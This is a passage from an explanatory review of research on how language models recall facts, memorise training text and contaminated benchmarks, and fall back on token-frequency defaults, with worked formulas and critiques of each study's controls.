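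### What differs inside the model

When Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on each scenario separately, only exact recall clearly reproduced the earlier result, in which the effect peaked in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. For guesses and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Results for two versions of Llama 2 supported these conclusions.

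Causal tracing found no decisive position for predictions based on heuristics, but Saynova and colleagues attribute them to late MLP layers at the last token, because the top-ranked word in those layers' output was often the final answer. This shows where the answer becomes visible, but switching those layers off would be a stronger test of whether they produce it.

Blocking attention to the subject also affected the scenarios differently. It lowered the probability of the answer by 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly at all for heuristics. The small effect on heuristics is puzzling, because a model can't guess that Hideyoshi is Japanese without using his name. Part of the explanation is that the heuristics set includes both answers based on the prompt's wording, which became more probable when the subject was blocked, and answers based on the name, which became slightly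 less probable. Information about the name may also have reached the last token through the words in between, because the test didn't block that route. Saynova and colleagues say the small effects need more analysis.

They then mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal parts. The average peaked in the middle layers, as in the original experiment, even though two thirds of the examples weren't exact recall. So the 2022 finding still describes recall, but an average like this can't show that every correct answer came from exact recall.

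The study covers only three models, from 2019 and 2023, and its prompts always put the subject first. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 different facts, each worded in several ways. Page views are a rough proxy for how often a subject appeared in training, and even a frequent subject can have facts that the model never learned. The pattern also changed somewhat for low-probability predictions.

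The comparison is also weakened by using only real, fairly well-known subjects for exact recall and only invented ones for heuristics. Some of the difference could come from how models process familiar and unfamiliar names. PRISM discards real subjects whose names hint at the answer, such as Lindgren, so the results don't show whether a model uses her name, the stored fact or both.

### Content and routing

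To retrieve a fact, a model needs to represent both the query and the answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues call these *routing* and *content* in *From Parameters to Answers* (September 2026). For the question "Which continent is Kenya located in?", the content is Africa, and the routing is whatever directs the model to the fact about Kenya. The same hidden state can contain both, so an edit that changes the answer may have altered either one.

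The main experiment used the hidden state at the end of the question in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers. Wei and colleagues averaged this state over two countries for each continent (Africa, Asia and Europe) and treated the differences between the averages as content. To get a candidate for the routing signal, they took two countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then removed the content part and a part related to choosing between items listed in a prompt.

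They either deleted this signal, by moving it to the midpoint between the two countries, or reversed it, by moving it to the other country's side. For comparison, they also made eight random edits of the same size. They tested the edits on 96 questions, which covered 24 new pairs of countries and two new wordings.

Deleting the signal at layer 32 reduced the right continent's lead over the other country's continent by 2.4 in log probability, more than any random edit did. Reversing the signal reduced the lead by 7.2. The right continent stayed ahead on all 96 questions after deletion and on 81 after reversal. Reversal also pushed the content at layer 36 towards the wrong continent, while deletion had no clear effect on it. So the signal can steer the model towards a different fact, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs the signal to form the content.

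The routing signal distinguished the two countries from the first layer, but editing it reliably hurt the answer only from layer 28, by which point the content already favoured the right continent on 97% of questions. This timing doesn't fit a simple process of looking up a fact and then using it. One possible reason is that the routing signal still contained some content. Wei and colleagues removed only two dimensions of continent information, estimated from six countries, and they acknowledge that this doesn't remove every way the model might represent a continent.

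The evidence for content is more consistent. In Qwen, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, deleting the content made answers worse through the late layers. Wei and colleagues also applied the change from Africa to Asia, taken from questions that asked for a noun, to questions that asked for an adjective. The answers shifted from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models. When the prompt assigned each continent a made-up code, such as "dax" for Africa, the same kind of edit worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly. The content is evidently more general than a particular word, but still tied to ordinary ways of naming a continent.

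Wei and colleagues also report a "handoff" from routing to content. Their prompts named two countries and asked about the first or the second, and they fitted one routing direction across all pairs to represent that choice. Deleting this shared direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones, while deleting content remained harmful. But when they fitted a separate direction for each pair in Qwen, deleting it still did substantial damage in the late layers. Those edits were about five times as large, which may account for some of the difference. The handoff therefore applies to the shared direction, and the model may well keep using other information about the request.

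A model may also retrieve two facts and then choose between them. Wei and colleagues asked a version of Qwen without post-training for the capital of one of two named countries. They edited the hidden state to switch the choice and tested whether the model could still produce either capital from the edited state. It could on 60% to 77% of questions, depending on the layer and the group of countries. None of the three post-trained models reached this final test.

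### How often the fact appeared in training

A model is more likely to recall a fact if its training text mentioned the subject often. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Automated software then checked whether the references were real. The main analysis covered 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

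$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality. A tenfold increase in the number of works went with a rise of about 0.08 in the score, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rise of 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families.

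Smith and colleagues suggest that models store more facts than they have separate dimensions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition would strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger model would have less interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of repetition, because a bigger topic has more papers to cite as well as more mentions of each. And since the task didn't fix which references to list, the models' output could be limited to famous ones.

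In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question under different names for the same subject, and used counts from the models' actual training text or a large sample of it. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also called the baseball player Stan Coveleski an actor when his surname was misspelled. "Actor" looks like a default that the model uses when a name fails to bring up the stored fact. Across 13 models, changes in spelling or punctuation did less harm than pseudonyms and abbreviations.

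Nishida and colleagues found that a subject's total frequency, under all its names, helped to predict accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name used in the question. When the question used Wikipedia's standard name, that name's own frequency added little or nothing to the prediction. These results suggest that models do not store a separate copy of each fact under every name. If they did, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. However, the correlations were below 0.2 after these controls, so frequency is a poor guide to whether a model will recall any one fact.

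*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect of frequency in a different kind of test. It compared how accurately OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about 100 documents when the names in the text were real and when they were fictitious. Accuracy did not fall more with fictitious names for documents whose real names were more common (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). The study averaged the counts of all the names in each document, which may have hidden an effect for individual facts.

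Rare facts can be present in the weights and still be hard to retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the answer. They counted it as known if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may correctly name the club where Oasis played its first show, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first show at that club.

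Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of popular facts (those from the most viewed fifth of pages) and 94.5% of rare ones (those from the least viewed fifth). Without reasoning first, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for rare ones. Smaller models had failed to store many rare facts.

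The measured gap between storage and recall depends on how easy the storage test is to pass. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but the passages were typically about 100 words long, and that much context may still have helped the models infer some answers. A model could also have passed by continuing a Wikipedia passage it had memorised word for word, without having learned the fact in a form it could use elsewhere.

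## Memorised text and contaminated tests

A model that continues a Wikipedia passage word for word may have stored the passage, or the wording may have been easy to predict. Similarly, a model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer, or the question may have been in its training data.

### When reproduction counts as memorisation

*Verbatim memorisation* is the ability to reproduce a particular training passage or value beyond what its general predictability would allow. Reproduction alone doesn't prove memorisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. The sequence may well be in the training text, but a model that has learned to count could write it without having stored it.

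In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out that a capable model will repeat a sentence from its prompt when asked, whether or not the sentence was in its training text. Such repetition is therefore not evidence of memorisation. Less obvious methods can fail in the same way. One searches for a string of tokens that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and treats the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter. With Llama 2 13B, the search finds a shorter string for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues found that it also does so for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2's training ended. So the method can't show that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's remark, though the model may have done so.

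Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called *contextual memorisation*, which compares two training runs. One includes the string in question, and the other uses the same text without it. The measure is based on the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability:

$$\text{mem} = \frac{L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}}$$

L_without is the lowest loss the model reaches on the string at any point in the training run that leaves the string out. If L_without is 0.50 and L_with is 0.20 (invented figures), the score is 0.6. If the model predicts the string just as well without having trained on it, as it might for a counting sequence, the score is 0.

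This measure can reverse conclusions about which strings a model memorises first. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequencies. Under a simpler measure, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string after 6 passes through the data and the others after 10 and 12. Under the contextual measure, it memorised the rarest string first. The frequent strings shared more of their grammar with the rest of the training text, so the model could predict them fairly well without seeing them, and it had to predict them better than that to count as having memorised them.

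The drawback is that the measure needs a new training run for every string. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this retraining by using unseen strings of the same frequency as stand-ins, which is easier in an artificial language with known rules than in English.

### Comparing with text the model can't have seen

Cooper and colleagues' own test works on a finished model:

1. Collect passages from the training text, along with control passages of the same kind that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training ended.
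2. Give the model the beginning of each passage and calculate the probability of the true continuation.
3. Count a training passage as memorised only if its continuation is more probable than those of almost all the controls.

For a passage *s* and *N* controls, the test calculates

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would count the passage as memorised. That rate is guaranteed only if the controls resemble the training passages in everything that affects the score except presence in the training text. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, since a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

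Tests for memorisation give fewer false positives when the model has to reproduce a longer continuation. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 newer ones. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so the predictability of the text could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the two rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Only one of the newer passages produced a match at that length, and its text turned out to have been in the training data.

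For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a more recent one by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token stretches and used the highest probability of any stretch in the newer book as the threshold. Quotations can make such a control unreliable, so they removed them first. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

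By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. The probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are this low because the probabilities of individual tokens multiply, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.3 gives a 50-token stretch a probability of only about 10⁻²⁶. A user would almost never see most of the memorised text. Even with 100,000 attempts per stretch, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish text that a model has memorised from text that someone could realistically extract.

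### How much models memorise

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied six families of models with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training text and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the share of sequences that a model reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of its size. The share varied much more between families, by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, so more capable models don't necessarily reproduce a larger share of their training text.

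These rates probably overstate memorisation, because models can also reproduce predictable text they haven't memorised, and the study had no unseen text for comparison. Code, mathematics and other highly structured text, which is often easy to predict, made up 74% of the sequences that Pythia-12B reproduced and 44% of those from OLMo 3 32B. Larger models are also better at prediction, which could explain some of the increase with size.

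The prompt also greatly affects how often a model reproduces its training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models and searched the models' full training text for matches with their output. The table shows how often an output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover four combinations of model and training text.

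| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% is for OLMo 3 32B. When Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of its matches, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Even when the prompt came from a training document, most long matches were with other documents. The models reproduced the document's next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. None of the three models had gone through post-training, so chatbots may behave differently. The study didn't test prompts that name a book or article without quoting it.

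### Signs of memorisation inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models. When they added noise to the hidden states after the first layer, later layers removed some of its effect, but they removed less of it for memorised sequences than for others. They then turned each layer's hidden states into token probabilities, much as Geva and colleagues did for facts. The correct tokens became more probable towards the late layers for both kinds of sequence, but memorised tokens had a clear lead well before the last layer.

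They then disabled attention heads one at a time to see which ones the memorised output depended on. In OLMo 3 32B, the most important fifth of heads overlapped by 97% between examples from the same type of text, but by only 22% between types (11% would be expected by chance). About 1.4% of heads were important for every type. The layers containing the important heads also differed between model families, so there doesn't seem to be a universal "memorisation circuit".

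It isn't clear how much of this is specific to memorisation. The memorised sequences contained a lot of code and other regular text, so the correct token could also be ahead early because the text is easy to predict. Running the same analysis on unseen text that the models predict equally well would help separate the two explanations.

### How test questions get into training data

*Contamination* means that the training data contains items later used to test the model, or their answers. MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, includes a question about how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. A model could have come across this problem in several forms:

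| Form in the training data | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| The question without the answer | The wording is familiar, so the model may interpret it more reliably, but it still has to find the answer |
| The question with the answer | The model can answer "7" without solving the problem, or reproduce a worked solution if it saw one |
| A paraphrase of the question | The model can match the test question to an answer it has seen, and filters that look for the exact wording miss the paraphrase |
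| Later discussion, such as a forum post about counting the divisors of 24 | The model can learn the answer or the trick without seeing the original question |

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways test material can enter a model's training data. Developers may collect the test files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the test. Post-training datasets may include similar questions, and some developers may add test items on purpose.

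No sharp line separates contamination from ordinary learning. A model that has seen the same method applied to 2³⁰ has learned something useful, and nobody would want to remove every such example from its training data.

### Tests for contamination

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for contamination in a model's behaviour.

**Completing a truncated question.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the original question, which is about 2²⁴, and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly from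 its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

A model can also complete a problem it hasn't memorised if the ending is predictable. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 3, although the contest took place after both models were released. Predictability becomes a less likely explanation as the missing part gets longer.

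**Guessing a masked option or word.** In this test, researchers hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is right, and ask it to fill in the gap. A variant hides a word in the question itself. But a model can sometimes fill the gap without having seen the question before. Options often follow a pattern, so a model that sees 10, 20 and 40 might guess 30, and anyone who knows some biology can complete "Plants make sugar from sunlight by ____".

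*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by hiding only words that are hard to predict from context, such as "hexagon" in a passage whose narrator calls someone "basically a hexagon". The method uses a small model to find these words, and counts a passage as memorised if the tested model restores at least two of them. On a mix of popular books and books published after training, about 82% of the passages flagged for GPT-4 came from the popular books. With a more common method, which compares the model's continuation with the original, the figure was 57%, barely better than chance. Popular books also differ from new ones in other ways, such as how often other texts quote and discuss them.

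One way to test for memorisation is to show a model a published text alongside slightly altered versions and have it pick the original. A model that has memorised the text should do better than chance. A model that hasn't could also do better than chance, because the alterations look unnatural or because it tends to choose the option in a certain position.

If a model relies on having seen a question, rewording the question should lower its accuracy. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with 100 questions from the MMLU exam. Across six models, accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, and by 7.0 points when it replaced key names with indirect descriptions. These changes can also lower accuracy without contamination, because a paraphrase can change a question's meaning and an indirect description adds a step of reasoning. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points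 on its paraphrases. The largest drops, 19.8 points in law and ethics, were based on about 17 questions per subject. Rewording unpublished questions in the same way would show how much accuracy falls without contamination.

Comparing test items from before and after a model's training cutoff can reveal memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the truncated problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. This comparison is useful because both years have the same format. Lower accuracy on newer questions is weaker evidence of memorisation, because those questions may be harder or may depend on events the model never learned about. New tests can also reuse old material, which would hide contamination.

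### Two studies with different baselines

Reddy M and Karmakar ran the masked-option and masked-word tests on 513 MMLU questions and six models. They flagged a question if the model's guess shared at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model restored the hidden word exactly. They flagged an average of 72.5% of questions per model, and they take this as strong evidence that the models had memorised most of the questions.

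The researchers compared this with random guessing, which they estimated would succeed about 5% of the time for the options and almost never for the words. But a language model doesn't choose words at random. The hidden word was always the longest suitable word in the question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time on average. It's impossible to tell how much of this comes from memorisation without running the same test on unpublished questions. If a model were flagged on 60% of new questions of the same kind (an invented figure), only 12.5 of the 72.5 percentage points would be left for memorisation to explain.

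DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement error. The model never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. In the paraphrase test, it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had memorised the content of MMLU but not the wording. A simpler explanation is that their software misread the model's answers.

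Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, included the control that the MMLU study lacked. They used the near-copy test on two models that choose from a list of options, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14. The texts were 200 published descriptions of places, each with coordinates, an address and a list of nearby places. They made the near-copies by changing the fifth decimal place of the coordinates and shifting the distances by 0.1 km. They also wrote 200 new descriptions by combining details of different places, and made near-copies of those in the same way. GPT-6 Luna picked the first option in 97% of queries, so they put the original in each of the four positions and averaged the results.

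| Model | Preferred the original, published texts | Preferred the original, never-published texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Jev-1.14 | 38.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-6 Luna did exactly as well on unpublished texts as on published ones. The difference for Jev-1.14 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), though a test with only 200 texts could have missed a small effect. The models seem to have picked up on something about the unaltered text itself. Both scored above the 25% expected by chance, so a study without the unpublished texts as a control could have reported clear signs of memorisation.

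MMLU may still be contaminated. The two studies tested different models on different material, and a model could easily have seen a famous exam many times without memorising the coordinates of obscure places. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for a sample of questions and found substantial parts of the question together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. Some contamination is therefore plausible, but we can't infer how much from the 72.5%.

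### Qwen2.5 and random rewards

Contamination can also distort research on training methods. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model tries to solve problems, and the training algorithm makes its successful attempts more probable. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5's mathematics scores improved even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little or nothing for Llama.

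Wu and colleagues repeated the result on MATH-500 and considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring out its ability, or it might have memorised the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete truncated MATH-500 problems, and it answered 53.6% of them correctly after seeing only the first 60% of the text. It answered only 2.0% correctly from the same share of the text on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Mathematical skill can't explain this difference, because solving a problem requires knowing the question.

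To see whether random rewards would help on new problems, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. They trained the model on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved the results. Random rewards did not reliably improve them, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

They also explain how a random reward could strengthen a memorised answer. The algorithm discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% away from its previous value. If the probability was 0.5, the algorithm pushes back when it falls below 0.4 or rises above 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. If it was 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm pushes back only against decreases. Tokens that were already likely therefore become even more likely.

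There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but it is less certain that memorisation explains all of the gains from random rewards. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the chat format, which had lowered its initial score. Training with random rewards would also strengthen answers that the model was confident about because it could solve the problem, not only those it had memorised. The long arithmetic expressions used as a control differ from MATH-500 in more than being new, so recent competition problems of similar difficulty would have been a closer comparison.

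### Forecasting outcomes that are already known

Economists often test a forecasting method on past data by checking what it would have predicted at the time. This doesn't work well for a language model if its training text includes what happened next. Newspapers and statistical agencies publish the outcomes, so the answers can end up in the training text even if nobody leaks a test.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that a model's forecasting skill can't be measured on such dates at all. To see why, let *r* be the share of outcomes that the model recalls and *s* its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

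$$A = r + (1 - r)s$$

Suppose a model correctly identifies whether a share price rose or fell 70% of the time. It could get this score by recalling nothing and having real skill (r = 0, s = 0.7), or by recalling 40% of the outcomes and guessing the others at random (r = 0.4, s = 0.5).

Asking a model directly for past values gives only a minimum for *r*, because the model may be influenced by information that it fails to state when asked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked models directly and found that they could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff. Neither telling the models to ignore everything after a certain date nor hiding identifying details prevented recall. A model may also be unable to identify precisely what information was available on a given day. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the dates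 of economic announcements only approximately, sometimes missing them by several days.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation, rather than trying to stop the model from using what it remembers.

The most direct check is to ask for forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this for US inflation in *ChatMacro*. When they told ChatGPT to imagine that it was forecasting at earlier dates, its accuracy was comparable to existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. Memorised outcomes would explain the difference, but so would a lack of recent data. Inflation figures from the preceding months are useful for any forecast, and the training text may include them for a past date but stop well short of the present.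 Giving the model the latest figures available at each forecast date would make the comparison fairer.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models on economic indicators that have not yet been officially released, so the models cannot have memorised the outcomes. Once a figure is released, it can end up in the next model's training data, and the same question no longer rules out memorisation.

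## Word frequencies and default answers

If an inflation figure is neither in the prompt nor memorised, a model still has to give every possible next token a probability. Its simplest fallback is how often each token appeared in its training text. This is a population prior for the widest possible class, all text.

Token frequencies are very uneven. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in the English Wikipedia for *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found that the ten most common made up about a quarter of the text. The best guess for the next token, without seeing the text before it, is therefore a very common one, such as "the".

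### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues looked for such guesses inside GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and checked which token ranked first after each layer.

One way to get that ranking is to multiply the hidden state by the output matrix, as Geva and colleagues did for facts. This method, called the *logit lens*, works badly in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match the output matrix. The *tuned lens* therefore applies a correction first, which it learns separately for each layer:

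$$\text{tuned lens}(h) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state after layer ℓ, *W*_U is the output matrix and Norm is the model's final rescaling step. Training adjusts the matrix *A* and the fixed vector *b* to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

After Pythia-6.9B's first layer, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first more than 75% of the time, but those tokens made up only 33% of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of the early top predictions. When a token outside the thousand most common ranked first after layer 1, it was almost never the final prediction.

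Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information. After one layer, attention has gathered little from earlier tokens, and the MLP layers that hold most stored facts come later. A common token is the best guess at that point, and words that fit the context replace it as later layers add information.

When Pythia-6.9B's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. Part of this difference is automatic, because if early layers predict "the" by default, they will match the final prediction whenever it is "the". Answers to factual questions are harder to explain this way. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because each token narrows down the next.

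### Could the lens create the pattern?

The logit lens doesn't show the pattern. In early layers it ranks mostly rare tokens at the top, a result that Gupta and colleagues reasonably dismiss as a sign that it can't decode those layers. But the tuned lens could rank "the" first even if nothing in the model favoured it. If a hidden state contained no information about the next token, the lens could do no better than produce the same output every time, using only *b*. Training would make that output match the average of the model's final predictions, in which common tokens rank highest.

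Gupta and colleagues argue that the lens isn't biased towards common tokens, because the average probability it gives each token matches the average in the model's final output. They also point out that common tokens dominate only in the early layers, although the lens for every layer has the same training objective. But a lens that fills in missing information with averages would produce both results.

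Their third argument is better. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and cut the weight of the token "the" in its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers, so it is unlikely that the lens predicts "the" so often merely because that token was common in its training data. A further check would be to train a lens that is given no hidden state and measure how much of the pattern it reproduces.

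Early hidden states probably contain little usable information about the next token. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the tuned lens predicted the next token correctly 9% of the time after the first layer and 39% after the last. There are exceptions, such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham", which already ranked first after the first layer. It is less certain that the model itself first ranks common words highly and then lowers them. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, reads a hidden state by estimating how small changes to it would affect the output, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that it also fails in early layers.

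Gupta and colleagues have firmer evidence for a different kind of default. When Pythia-6.9B had to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the two allowed labels rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network. The choice between them came later, and "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. To test this without a lens, they patched the hidden state from a film-review prompt into a run on a multiple-choice exam question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The experiment supports the idea that models first gather the possible answers and then choose, but it doesn't test the claim about common words.

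### Token frequency neurons

Token frequencies also matter in the last layer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Pythia 410M, whose public training text allowed them to count every token. They measured how far the model's output was from the overall token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{freq}} \| P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_i P_{\text{freq}}(i) \log \frac{P_{\text{freq}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

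The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For example, a vocabulary might have only two tokens, "the" with a frequency of 80% and "Chile" with 20%. If the model gives "Chile" a probability of 90%, the divergence is 1.36. If it gives "Chile" 40%, the divergence is 0.09.

In Pythia 410M, the divergence between the model's output and the plain token frequencies tended to be smaller when the model was less certain, meaning it spread its probability over more tokens. Some of this is expected, because an output that puts nearly all its probability on one token can't look much like the overall distribution. So Stolfo and colleagues also looked for a mechanism.

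They found it in individual neurons, which are the numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two matrices. A *token frequency neuron* changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency *f*. If the neuron adds *a* log *f*, softmax turns this into

$$p_{\text{new}}(i) \propto p_{\text{old}}(i) \cdot f_i^{\,a}$$

If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "Chile" and *a* is 0.1, the neuron roughly doubles the probability of "the" relative to "Chile". If *a* is −0.1, it roughly halves it.

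To identify these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues did two ablations on each neuron in the last layer:

1. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed.
2. They did the same again, but adjusted the logits so that the overall tilt towards common or rare tokens stayed as it was before the ablation.

A neuron that works through token frequency should matter much less in the second test. Several neurons fitted this description, and ablating them also changed the KL divergence considerably. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well.

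When one neuron in Pythia 410M is more active, the output moves closer to the token frequencies and the model becomes less confident. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the true frequencies means making those tokens less likely.

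*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews later research in which the neurons that handle frequency are scattered across the network but act together, with no sign of a dedicated module.

### Rules built from training counts

Token frequencies don't depend on the prompt. A slightly better guess is based on what usually follows the prompt's last few words. A run of *n* tokens is called an *n-gram*. The prediction is a simple proportion, as with the letter counts described earlier, except that the counts come from the training text rather than the prompt.

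Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well such counts can reproduce a model's predictions. His rules use up to seven preceding tokens and can keep, drop or generalise each one. Three possible rules for text that ends in "the tired dog" are:

| Treatment of "tired" | What the rule looks up in the training text |
|---|---|
| Keep it | What followed "the tired dog" |
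| Drop it | What followed "the dog" |
| Allow any token in its place | What followed "the", any one token, and "dog" |

For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token. He used a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger model trained on Wikipedia. The test passages were not in the training text.

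| Rules available | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each prediction, up to one preceding token | 30% | 24% |
| Best rule for each prediction, up to seven preceding tokens | 79% | 68% |
| One fixed rule: the longest match, up to seven tokens | 57% | 44% |

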